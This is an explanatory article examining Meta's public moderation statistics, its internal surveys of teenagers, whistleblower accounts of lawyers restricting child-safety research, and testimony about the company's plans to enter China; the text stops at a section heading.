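The same team estimated the figure for violence and incitement at 0.6 percent. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), staff made such estimates by running the software on a sample of posts and asking human moderators to check its work. Some of the internal documents count views, but one quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* counts posts. It estimates that Meta was deleting under 5 percent of the hate speech on Facebook, a figure its author called optimistic. One viral post can draw more views than thousands of obscure ones, so the two counts could have differed widely, but both came out in the low single digits. Staff also got similar results two years apart, which makes the order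 of magnitude more trustworthy than any exact figure.

Zuckerberg's wording overstated what the proactive rate measures. The rate is based on whether Meta or a user found a post first, not on who decided to remove it. Rosen wrote that the software also passes posts to human reviewers.

Part of the shortfall came from Meta's decision to let its software delete only posts that it rated as very likely violations. A lower threshold would also have deleted posts by people describing or condemning abuse. Such wrongful removals do real harm, but users around the world ranked them as the least of their concerns in a Meta survey that Ars Technica describes. In some places the software barely worked. Meta had no dictionary of slurs in Afghanistan's languages and estimated that it identified 0.23 percent of the hate speech posted there. Missed posts also weakened the penalties for repeat offenders.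 A Meta data scientist calculated in 2020 that if the company missed 95 percent of violations, a group might commit 100 before it collected the five strikes that counted against it.

In 2019 Meta made it harder for users to report posts, as in the example, and cut the time that reviewers spent on hate speech complaints. According to the Journal, this inflated the apparent success of the software in Meta's public statistics. One author wrote in an internal report, "We may have moved the needle too far", and a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had since removed some of the barriers. Meta was more likely trying to save money than to deceive. Human moderators cost it $104 million in 2019, three-quarters of it for answering user reports, and the company wanted to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15 percent. Still, Meta kept publishing a rate that had risen partly because there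 were fewer complaints.

Haugen's complaint to the SEC, as Jim Hamilton's blog (2021) summarises it, contrasted Meta's claim to remove over 90 percent of "identified hate speech" with internal records of 3 to 5 percent. This does not show that Meta's claim was false, since it covered only the hate speech Meta had identified. But people misunderstood the statistic. Senator Josh Hawley said at a 2023 hearing that Meta had been telling Congress and parents that its AI found and removed 90 percent of several kinds of abusive material. According to a Washington Post account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Meta removed 94 percent of the hate speech it found, which is not what the proactive rate measures either. Either the newspaper or Zuckerberg misstated the statistic. Rosen stated the limitation clearly in October 2021, writing that the rate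 "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but by then the internal estimates had leaked.

### Meta's preferred measure

Rosen's main reply was that critics were looking at the wrong number. He wrote that Meta judges itself by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to content that breaks its rules. The latest figure for hate speech on Facebook was 0.05 percent, or 5 views in every 10,000, and it had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters.

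Prevalence can be low in the invented example even though Meta removed only 400 of the 10,000 hateful posts. If the 9,600 posts still on the platform get 50 views each, they produce 480,000 views. If users view 960 million items in total, and Meta removed the other 400 posts before anyone saw them, prevalence is 480,000 ÷ 960,000,000 = 0.05 percent. If Meta then ranks the remaining posts lower, so that they get 25 views each, users see half as much hate speech and prevalence halves, although Meta has removed no more posts. Rosen was right that a count of removals doesn't reflect the effect of ranking posts lower.

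To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views from Facebook or Instagram. At least two human reviewers judge whether the content in each view breaks the rules, and a third settles any disagreement. Because the sample comes from what people see, it can include posts that neither the software nor any user caught, which the proactive rate cannot. The sample leaves out some languages and parts of the apps, though the parts it covers account for more than 90 percent of views. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

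A tiny percentage of views can still amount to a great deal of hate speech. Meta first published its hate speech figure in November 2020, reporting that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views were of hate speech. The next day the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that daily Facebook users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year, according to Fortune (2020).

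Meta also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021, when Meta put hate speech prevalence on Facebook at 0.02 to 0.03 percent. Rosen said no other company had volunteered for such an audit. In May 2022 the firm concluded that Meta had calculated the figures fairly in all material respects, but it gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how Meta had labelled content under them. Prevalence depends on those labels, so a reviewer who wrongly clears a hateful post lowers the figure, and an auditor who checks only the calculation will not notice.

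### Asking users what happened to them

Béjar thought Meta was measuring the wrong thing. In his Senate testimony on 7 November 2023, transcribed by Hendrix, he complained that Meta preferred to enforce its own narrow rules whether or not this reduced the harm teenagers experienced. When he first worked at Meta, on a team called Protect and Care, he met regularly with Zuckerberg and other executives, who he says supported the work. When he returned to advise Instagram's wellbeing team, he found that Meta had removed most of the tools for children from his earlier time there.

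His team created a recurring survey called Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, or BEEF, which covered about 238,000 users, according to The Record. It asked Instagram users what had happened to them in the past seven days. That is easier to answer than the 2019 studies' questions about where their feelings came from, because a 14-year-old girl who knows that a stranger propositioned her last week may not know why she is unhappy.

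In the 2021 results for 13- to 15-year-olds:

- 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days, and 27 percent reported them over a longer period;
- 11 percent said someone had bullied them in the past seven days, under a broad definition that included insults and exclusion;
- between one in five and one in four, depending on which of Béjar's answers one follows, had seen it happen to someone else;
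- one in five had seen a post that made them feel bad about themselves.

The results for this age group come from only part of the sample. People who have had a bad week may also be more willing to answer, or may mistakenly report an older incident as happening in the past seven days. Béjar says he asked 20 or 30 people at Meta, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, whether anything in his data was inaccurate, and nobody pointed to an error.

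Senator Blumenthal contrasted the survey's 11 percent with a Meta claim that bullying and harassment made up only 0.08 percent of content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) gives an even lower figure for Instagram, 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views from July to September 2021. The survey result is about 200 times that.

Counting views instead of people can produce a gap of that size by itself. If teenagers each view 2,000 posts and comments a week and prevalence is 0.055 percent, they see an average of 1.1 items each that break the bullying rules. If chance alone decides who sees what, about two-thirds of the teenagers see at least one such item. If all the bullying reaches one teenager in ten, those teenagers see an average of 11 items each and the rest see none. Prevalence is 0.055 percent in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many teenagers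 encounter bullying or how bad it gets for those who encounter the most. Even if Meta sampled private messages, a sexual advance in one would add only one view to a total of many billions.

The survey also covered behaviour that Meta's rules allow. Its bullying question asked whether anyone had disrespected the user or left them out, as well as whether anyone had threatened or insulted them. Béjar described a post in which one pupil promises that another, unnamed pupil will never get invited to a party again. Meta would leave the post up, and a reviewer labelling a sample for prevalence would not count it as a violation, but the targeted pupil would answer yes to the bullying question.

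Meta could fairly object that no company can forbid people to leave each other out, and that a question this broad mixes cruelty with ordinary friction. The objection is much weaker for sexual advances to 13-year-olds. It also does not address Béjar's proposal, which mostly did not involve deletion. He wanted a button that let children tell Instagram a message was unwelcome, whatever it said. Meta would then tell the sender that the message was inappropriate, and take further steps only if the sender persisted. This would have let Meta respond to many kinds of harm without broad bans on speech.

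### The email of October 2021

Béjar sent the findings to Zuckerberg, Mosseri, Sheryl Sandberg (then chief operating officer) and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. He asked them to change Meta's culture as well as its products. Zuckerberg did not reply, and neither he nor Sandberg met with Béjar. Béjar said a message like that had got him a meeting within 24 hours in his earlier job. He sent Mosseri more statistics on 14 October and the two met, but Béjar testified that no executive's response suggested Meta would act.

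Béjar had spent a year assuming that the leadership did not know. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, was the first person he asked who could give the percentages from memory. Béjar found this "heartbreaking". That part of the account rests on his recollection, whereas the email is in the Senate's record. Béjar was careful about the executives' motives. When Senator Blackburn asked whether they had ever weighed profits against these protections, he answered, "Not in my presence."

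In November 2021, weeks after the email, Rosen published Meta's first prevalence figures for bullying. He wrote that bullying was among the hardest problems to address because so much depends on context, and pointed to new warnings that appeared when a user typed something potentially abusive. His post did not mention the survey. In December, Mosseri told the Senate that Instagram did not allow bullying, researched it in order to make changes, and had built tools so that people "never have to see it". According to Blumenthal, senators also asked Mosseri about suicide, and he did not disclose that about 7 percent of users came across content promoting suicide or self-harm each week.

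Béjar told Blackburn that Mosseri's statement about bullying was "profoundly misleading" at a time when the public figure was a fraction of one percent. He agreed that Meta did research but denied that it made changes. That denial is too sweeping, because the warnings were a change, though he would probably have classed them with the features he called a "placebo" for parents and regulators. But his complaint about disclosure is strong, and he made much the same case at the states' trial in 2026. Meta had asked teenagers directly about the harms that worried the senators, but instead of those results it published the percentage of views that were of content that broke its rules. This is stronger evidence of a lack of candour than the dispute over the proactive rate, because Meta's leaders had the more relevant figures in an email when Mosseri testified.

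### What Meta publishes in 2026

Béjar told senators that unwanted sexual advances toward teenagers would fall quickly if Zuckerberg had to announce the percentage of teenagers who received them along with Meta's quarterly earnings. Meta's regular reports are still about content. The page on hateful conduct in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the proactive rate, and figures for appeals and restored posts. None of these counts the people who encountered abuse.

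Meta now issues the reports twice a year instead of every quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said the change was meant to match the timetable of European Union rules. The figures are still broken down by quarter, so the main effect is that outsiders get them later. In 2025 Meta also began to publish its enforcement precision, the share of its actions against content that are correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram for the first half of the year, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Engineers normally report precision together with recall, the share of all rule-breaking content that a system catches. The low internal estimates that Haugen disclosed were of recall. Precision alone favours a company that removes little, because a system that acts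 only on the most obvious cases is rarely wrong.

Prevalence figures can at least show when harmful content increases. After Zuckerberg loosened Meta's content rules in January 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09 percent, and bullying and harassment also rose, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta published these increases itself and attributed the rise in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistaken removals.

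A dispute in June 2026 shows the limits of prevalence as a measure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats and racist and gendered abuse against American lawmakers had jumped after the rule changes, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". But abuse of a few hundred politicians could multiply without noticeably changing an average over all of Facebook. And once Meta permits a kind of post, it stops counting those posts towards prevalence, however many people see them. Meta's figure therefore doesn't refute the group's report, though this doesn't prove the group right about the scale of the increase.

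Meta is also changing how it measures prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools were helping to estimate it and that the next reports would reflect this. The tools could let Meta label far larger samples in more languages. But if the software that moderates posts and the software that measures prevalence both miss the same slur, prevalence will look lower than it is. Human reviewers would have to keep checking a random part of the sample to reveal such errors, and outsiders would need to see the results.

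In December 2021 Haugen asked the House for "the ability to audit what they tell us", and outsiders still have only part of it. Researchers can study posts through a database called the Meta Content Library, and Meta says in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it widened access in the second half of 2025. To recalculate prevalence, they would need a random sample of what people viewed and the verdicts of Meta's reviewers. Outsiders can also test how Meta moderates. For Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), monitors assessed 232 hateful Facebook posts, watched whether Meta removed them unprompted, and then tried its reporting and appeals systems. Such a test can expose failures in one country, but it cannot give a removal rate for Facebook as a whole because the monitors chose the posts.

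Béjar's survey would be the easiest measure for outsiders to repeat, because a polling firm can ask teenagers about their week without Meta's permission. But only Meta can draw a random sample of Instagram's users and compare their answers with what they saw there.

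## How research on children was restricted after 2021

Béjar could count the teenagers who had received sexual advances because Meta let its staff ask them. Six current and former Meta researchers say the company became far less willing to allow such questions after Haugen's disclosures. They took their complaint to Congress, and The Washington Post reported it on 8 September 2025. The next day two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

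Both had moved in early 2022 to Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes virtual reality (VR) headsets. Sattizahn was the only researcher working on abuse across its VR software, and Savage was for a time the only one studying whether that software was safe for children. A headset replaces what its wearer sees and hears with a simulated place, where strangers appear as bodies that can approach, surround and touch the wearer's virtual body. In her prepared text, *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she argued that abuse in VR is more disturbing than the same abuse on a phone, particularly for young children, though she called the research on its effects "still in its infancy".

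### Lawyers at every stage

Until 2021, any Meta employee could read the company's research on teenagers. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) quotes an internal document that explained the later changes by saying Meta now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". In a letter to Zuckerberg a week after the hearing, ten senators from both parties said that a Social Issues Protocol required extra review of studies on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking (U.S. Senate, 2025).

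Sattizahn called the new system a "funnel of manipulation" and described it in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) and his testimony. He said Meta assigned a lawyer to each researcher in a sensitive field, and the lawyer could reject a topic, a method or a single question before a study began. Lawyers could also monitor the fieldwork and stop it. They regularly required outside contractors to collect the data, and Sattizahn said they told him this was so the data could be erased if it proved "too sensitive". After a researcher wrote a report, lawyers asked for lines or slides to be removed, then decided which colleagues could read it. Researchers had to delete their raw data within 90 days to protect participants' privacy, so a finding that lawyers cut from a report would soon be known only to the people who remembered seeing it.

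Sattizahn (2025) states in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that lawyers edited nearly every report he published after 2021. Savage doubted that her reports from the first half of 2022 would have passed review in 2023, which suggests that the controls kept tightening.

She recalled research managers and her assigned lawyer telling her that the controls would protect researchers if their work leaked. The legal department also told her that they would "mitigate risk" to Meta. Sattizahn's testimony was more damaging. He said lawyers told him dozens of times that Meta did not want certain data because an outside audit would reveal that the company had known about the harm. He said his manager thought he might well be right but told him to follow the lawyers' instructions.

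It is less clear how far up the company this went. Sattizahn said that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued in comment threads with researchers who objected to the restrictions. He also said that teams used to prepare presentations for "Zuck reviews", but that after 2021 managers would say only that work had gone "up the chain". By his account, managers explained that Meta did not want a record of Zuckerberg reviewing sensitive material. This would be serious if true, but it is Sattizahn's recollection of what managers said about someone else's motives.

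### The questions that Meta removed

The clearest example concerns a survey of VR users that Sattizahn launched in January 2023. Of those surveyed, 44 percent said they had experienced some kind of harm in VR in the past three weeks, most often rudeness. Among women, 23 percent reported receiving verbal sexual advances and 47 percent said that harm in VR had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 9 percent and 23 percent of men. Sattizahn says that a Meta lawyer then told him to remove the questions about emotional and psychological harm from future surveys. When he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." By his account, she did not say that the questions produced unreliable answers, which would have been a reasonable ground for dropping them. Meta lost the means of finding out whether the distress was getting better or worse.

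Savage said Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children met in VR. She instead read public reviews in Meta's app store, where people complained of bullying, grooming and sexual acts involving children. Reviews can show that such things happen, but not how often. Savage also told senators that most of the users she met in VR were audibly under 13, and that any child in a social space there would come across something very inappropriate. Her impressions from using the headset are weak evidence for a rate. A proper study could have produced a better figure, but she says Meta would not let her do one.

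Meta was meanwhile lowering its minimum age for the headset from 13 to 10, under the name Project Salsa. Savage asked to study children aged 10 to 12 for the project. She says her lawyer took months to identify a way to do it and never gave permission. She also says that before deciding to lower the age, Meta had researched whether the hardware suited children of that age, but not whether the content did.

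Her other main proposal, Project Horton, would have examined ways to determine users' real ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the official record of the hearing, records her confirmation that the chief technology officer had approved it and that it had more than $1 million in funding. Meta then cancelled it without telling her why. She said that, to her knowledge, only Zuckerberg could have overruled the approval. Meta says research leaders in Reality Labs dropped the study because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that the parental controls were already public when Meta approved Horton, so they could not have been a new reason to cancel it. That weakens Meta's explanation considerably, though it does not show that Zuckerberg made the decision. The approval also shows that at least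 one senior executive was willing to fund research with awkward implications.

In another case, some parents surveyed in 2023 had mentioned children under 13 who used the headsets. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out advice, published by the Post, in which a Meta lawyer told the researcher to phrase a question so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". According to Blumenthal's summary, the lawyer also said that they could not destroy answers they had already collected. She was evidently trying to follow the rules on keeping evidence while ensuring that Meta collected less of it. Meta said she was helping the researcher keep to the approved purpose of his study, which did not include collecting information about younger children. That is a fair description of her task, but it does not explain why Meta had approved a purpose that excluded younger children.

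### The interview in Germany

Meta resumed headset sales in Germany in late 2022, after a break of about two years over how it treated user data. It then sent researchers to interview families there. During one visit, Sattizahn testified, a boy described how strangers in VR had asked his younger brother, aged about eight or nine, for sex acts and nude photographs. Sattizahn said that Meta tried to stop the questioning, but that the horrified mother kept asking her son to continue. He said Meta later had the team delete the recordings and all its notes. TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* reports that a second researcher, whose work focused on young users, also alleged that Sattizahn's supervisor had ordered the deletion.

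Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly suppressed research about how dangerous its VR headsets are*. The company said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with two privacy laws. The American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data about people of any age.

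Sattizahn and Savage reply that these laws apply only when a company collects data directly from a young child or records details that identify one. They say nobody had interviewed the younger brother and the mother had consented. This is a good answer on COPPA, but they are too confident about the GDPR, which protects information about an identifiable person whoever supplies it. A recording of a boy talking about his brother in the family's home could easily identify the brother. Meta may therefore have had a sound reason to delete the recording, but it had no obvious privacy reason to delete a note that strangers had sexually approached a child of eight or nine in VR, with nothing in it to identify the family. Sattizahn also says he heard at the time that the material was "too risky" for Meta, a reason the privacy laws do not explain.

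### What rests on documents

The six researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents, including internal messages, memos and presentations. Footnotes in the senators' letter distinguish the statements from the documents.

| Allegation | Internal documents cited | Sworn statements cited |
|---|---|---|
| Research on sensitive subjects needed extra review | Two | None |
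| Lawyers altered or blocked studies, limited who could see them and required the destruction of data | Three | Two |
| Lawyers gave regulatory concerns and Meta's reputation as reasons for refusing studies | One | One |
| Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to talk of dieting or body image | None | Two |
| Meta removed accounts of abuse from research and made the findings look better | None | Two |
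| Meta blocked or cancelled work on identifying users' ages in VR | None | One |

A document may exist even where the middle column is marked "none", because a sworn statement may describe one. Still, the existence of the controls is better documented than what lawyers cut from particular reports. The German case depends on the memories of people who were involved, because the alleged order was to destroy the record. Memory was also unreliable on numbers. Senator Amy Klobuchar told Sattizahn that 36 percent of users in his own results reported frequent unwanted sexual advances, while he remembered 10 to 20 percent for several kinds of sexual abuse and offered to check.

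Sattizahn has a grievance against Meta. Senator Chuck Grassley said that Meta rated his work above expectations in March 2023, that he warned managers about breaches of COPPA that October, and that Meta dismissed him six months later. The sequence could indicate retaliation, and the dismissal could also make him a harsher witness. Savage, who now does research at eBay, has a less obvious stake.

### The count of 180 studies

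Meta said the researchers had stitched a few examples together to fit a "predetermined and false narrative". Its spokesman Andy Stone added that the company had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022, including some on young people. That number does not refute the six, who say that lawyers restricted what researchers could ask and report, not that Meta stopped the research. Sattizahn points out that he and the other five carried out many of the studies in Stone's count. Savage adds that approved studies are not always completed, as Project Horton showed. To answer the charge, Meta would have to publish the proposals it refused and drafts of reports from before and after legal review. The senators asked for the refused proposals and the reasons for refusing them.

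Meta also said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, which again did not answer the accusation, because nobody had alleged a blanket ban. It did respond directly when it told the Post that lawyers only gave advice, that research leaders decided which studies to pursue, and that lawyers never edited results. Sattizahn and Savage say this is false. Within weeks, a judge in a separate case described some of the lawyers' advice.

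### The ruling on lawyers' advice

The attorney general of the District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over some internal documents in that case, then tried to take them back, arguing that they contained confidential legal advice. Attorney-client privilege normally protects such advice from the other side in a lawsuit so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers. As the D.C. Superior Court noted in its order, the party claiming the privilege has to prove that it applies. Under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege does not protect advice that a client sought in order to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. For example, a company can ask its lawyer in confidence whether a past decision was legal, but not how to mislead a regulator about it.

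In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the exception applied and barred Meta from taking the documents back, according to MLex's *Meta can't use privilege to hide documents, DC judge says* (2025). She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its potential liability or engage in fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her as saying that Meta's lawyers explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research. She concluded that they did this specifically to limit Meta's liability. Meta disagreed and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

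Probable cause means reasonable grounds for belief, which is much less than proof of fraud. But the ruling supports Sattizahn and Savage in an important respect, because it came from a different dispute and the judge had the lawyers' written advice. It also affects how Meta's denials should be read. If a researcher removes a passage because a lawyer said to, Meta can say that the lawyer did not edit anything, and if the original data still exist, it can say that nobody destroyed a finding. A reader of the finished report would not learn from either statement that something was missing.

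Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in January 2026, saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before its case has finished. The appeal court refused in July 2026 because the ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). This left the ruling in force but did not establish that it was correct, since a ruling can be wrong even if the error is open to dispute. The Chamber, a business lobby, had filed a brief supporting Meta and regards the ruling as an expansion of the exception.

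A federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, in litigation against several social media companies. The judge said that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). The question is close because careful companies do train staff to watch what they write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Sattizahn told the Senate that such deference to lawyers was "pure Meta", but he based this on one earlier employer, Sony, and on what people from other firms had told him. The guide's title suggests that the habit is more widespread. Advising a researcher to avoid careless accusations is ordinary legal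 work, but it becomes concealment when the advice removes an accurate finding that a parent or regulator would want to know.

### Project Mercury

Meta may have been reluctant to pursue unwelcome results even before Haugen's leak. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, school districts suing the company described a 2020 internal experiment called Project Mercury. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the filing, those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work because the results were bad for the company, and dismissed them internally as a product of hostile media coverage. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed.

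The objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know that they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. A week is also short, and the participants were Facebook users in general, so the result is weak evidence about children. But the experiment could compare people who had stopped using Facebook with people who had carried on, which the Instagram surveys could not do. The usual response to a flawed experiment on an important question is to run a better one, for example with a longer break and with records of behaviour as well as self-reports. In 2021 Meta objected that the leaked surveys could not show cause. If the plaintiffs are right, it already had an unfavourable result from an experiment designed to do so, and did not mention it.

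### Why a leak can lead to less research

A company that studies whether its product hurts people creates evidence against itself. Suppose two firms sell equally dangerous apps. The first surveys its users, finds that one in ten has been harmed, and decides that the remedy would cost too much. The second does no such research. If both are sued, the first has to explain its internal report, while the second can say it did not know about the harm. The first is therefore in the weaker legal position, even though it behaved better until it declined to act.

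COPPA strengthens this incentive, because a service not aimed at children has duties under the law when it has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. The senators accused Meta of trying to avoid such knowledge. Savage described a commercial reason to avoid it as well, saying that accurate ages would have obliged the company to close so many accounts that its usage figures would have fallen.

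Haugen's disclosures gave Meta's managers reason to think that even tentative research might hurt the company badly if it leaked. They could have published more of their research themselves, with the caveats included. According to Savage, they cracked down on researchers instead. She told senators she was worried that her own testimony would make things worse for former colleagues.

Leaks can still be justified, because without Haugen's the public would not have learned of the Instagram research. A company also takes a risk by not studying a danger, since it cannot fix what it has not identified and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The D.C. ruling makes it riskier for lawyers to edit a finished report, but it could also encourage a cautious company to refuse a study at the outset so that there is no report to edit. In 2021 Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted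 to ignore research would build a large research programme. Sattizahn's answer to the Senate was that the company needed some studies as a "paper trail", while the most sensitive work went where few colleagues would see it.

Both witnesses wanted the law to give researchers outside Meta access to its data, as Senator Chris Coons has proposed in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Sattizahn did not think voluntary schemes would be enough. On 29 January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate, Meta announced a pilot with the non-profit Center for Open Science to let academics study Instagram and well-being. The Center chose the proposals, but Meta kept the right to evaluate each request for data, which Sattizahn regarded as a veto. The data also left out the posts and messages that users had seen, so a researcher could learn, for example, how long a teenager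 had spent on Instagram but not whether she had been looking at holiday photos or advice on starving herself.

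## The attempt to enter China and what Congress was told

While Sattizahn and Savage accused Meta of keeping unwelcome research from the public, Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former policy director, accused its leaders of deceiving the US government about China. She told a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that they had spent years negotiating with Chinese officials over a version of Facebook that would censor posts and give Beijing access to users' data, and that Meta had then lied to Congress. Her prepared statement made stronger claims than her answers under questioning, and the documents that senators displayed often support weaker claims than either.

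### Project Aldrin

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. According to a letter the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) sent to Zuckerberg, Meta drew up a three-year plan in 2014 to enter the Chinese market, code-named Project Aldrin. The plan came to include a Chinese partner company, censorship tools and government access to user data. The senators took these details from press reports about Wynn-Williams's memoir, but wrote that internal records they had reviewed corroborated them. In a later letter, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2025) quoted a description of Aldrin as a version of Facebook "that complies with China's content laws".

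Wynn-Williams testified that she had never worked on another project that Zuckerberg led so closely. He learned Mandarin, practised it every week with employees, and travelled to China more than to any other country. He met Lu Wei, then the head of China's internet regulator. She was well placed to see this because she arranged his meetings with world leaders. She also alleged that a member of Meta's board was on the payroll for the project.

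Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025). He added that Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in China and that the press had reported the details for over a decade. Much of that is true. The New York Times reported in November 2016 that Meta had developed software to keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places, with China in mind. In August 2017 it reported that a little-known Chinese company had released a Meta photo-sharing app, Colorful Balloons, without Meta's name on it.

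But readers in 2017 did not know that Meta's privacy staff had discussed giving Beijing access to data from Hong Kong, or that a Chinese official had asked the company to deal with a dissident's page. Those two details emerged in 2025, so it is fair to call the testimony old news only where it covers the existence of the project and the censorship software.

Meta says it eventually chose not to pursue the ideas it had explored, and that Zuckerberg announced this in 2019. Zuckerberg gave a different account in a speech at Georgetown University that year. He said he had worked hard to bring Meta's services to China but could never agree on terms with the government, and "they never let us in". Failing to agree implies that Meta turned something down, though he did not say what. Still, his account is closer to Meta being kept out than to it walking away on principle, and walking away would have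 shown more about its priorities.

### The testimony claim by claim

Meta's general denial applies to every claim in the table, so the fourth column lists only its more specific replies.

| Claim | Document shown | Inference | Meta's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship tool | Staff chat about a test of blocking traffic from China | Meta built the tool to China's specifications | It explored ideas and dropped them | Well supported, though the officials' part rests on her testimony |
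| Use in Hong Kong and Taiwan | None on this point | Meta switched part of the tool on there | None specific | Unproven; she said both "activated" and "planned" |
| Data of Chinese and Hong Kong users | Privacy team's email about the negotiations | Leaders were ready to give Beijing access | It explored ideas and dropped them | Supported as a plan that never took effect |
| Americans' data | None; she described engineers' written warnings | Leaders decided to give Beijing access | None specific | Overstated; by her own account, a risk that leaders accepted |
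| Undersea cable | None | Meta linked the US to China until Congress intervened | False | Partly wrong |
| Removal of Guo Wengui | Notes of a talk with a Chinese official | Meta removed him because Beijing asked | He had published other people's personal information | Pressure shown, cause not shown |
| AI briefings from 2015 | None at the hearing; senators later cited a plan for a 2017 meeting | Meta helped China compete with American firms | None specific | Credible first-hand claim with few details |
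| Llama's role in Chinese AI | None | Llama made DeepSeek and military models possible | One outdated model is irrelevant | Some military use reported; DeepSeek claim mostly wrong |
| $18 billion business in China | None; she cited Meta's financial filings | Meta offers its services in China | The money comes from advertisers based there | Figure right, inference misleading |

### A tool with a "chief editor"

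Wynn-Williams said the tool counted each post's views and automatically sent any post that passed 10,000 to someone Meta called the chief editor for review. Since most posts never reach that many people, a fairly small staff could have concentrated on those that were spreading. The chief editor could also turn off the service in a region such as Xinjiang, or restrict it around sensitive dates such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Fortune (2025) reported a harsher version that she gave the BBC, in which Zuckerberg considered hiding viral posts until Chinese officials had reviewed them.

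She testified that officials tested the tool and told Meta what to change. They wanted to be sure, for example, that it could recognise and filter images. No document that senators displayed confirms those tests, but one would expect them from a regulator deciding whether to admit a foreign network.

Hawley read aloud the main document on the tool, an internal chat about a "phase zero". In it, staff proposed to identify the traffic that China currently blocked and have Facebook block it instead, to test whether they could recognise all traffic from China. One called this a "good way to build trust" and another wrote "let's do it". Wynn-Williams understood the chat to be about activating the censorship tools for the Chinese Communist Party. The chat is strong evidence that staff wanted to show Beijing they could do its censoring. It does not establish that the test went ahead, or that ordinary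 Facebook users noticed one.

The claim about Hong Kong and Taiwan matters more, because people there could use Facebook freely. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Wynn-Williams told Senator Blumenthal that the view counters "were not just installed but activated" in both places. Minutes later he asked whether the chief editor would cover only mainland China or whether Meta planned to include other places. She replied, "they planned to cover Hong Kong and Taiwan, is my understanding".

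The two answers may be compatible. Counting views is harmless in itself, and Meta could have run the counters in Hong Kong while a chief editor with power over posts there was still only planned. If that is what she meant, Meta had installed part of a system for censoring people outside mainland China but had not yet used it to censor them. The press rarely drew this distinction. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook’s Zuckerberg oversaw censorship tool for China* (2025), for instance, reported her as saying that Zuckerberg's tool "was used in Hong Kong and Taiwan". Hawley said that the privacy team's email showed an agreement on censorship tools for Hong Kong, but the passages he read out were about access to data. Meta could settle the matter by releasing records showing when engineers switched on the counters and what happened to posts that reached 10,000 views.

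Wynn-Williams told Senator Klobuchar that Meta had shown the Chinese Communist Party it could remove content expertly and very fast when motivated. This is a fair point about effort, but the tool that officials tried out was never used on hundreds of millions of Chinese users. The trial therefore cannot show how well Meta would have censored them, let alone how well it could remove bullying or fraud elsewhere.

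### Whose data Beijing could have seen

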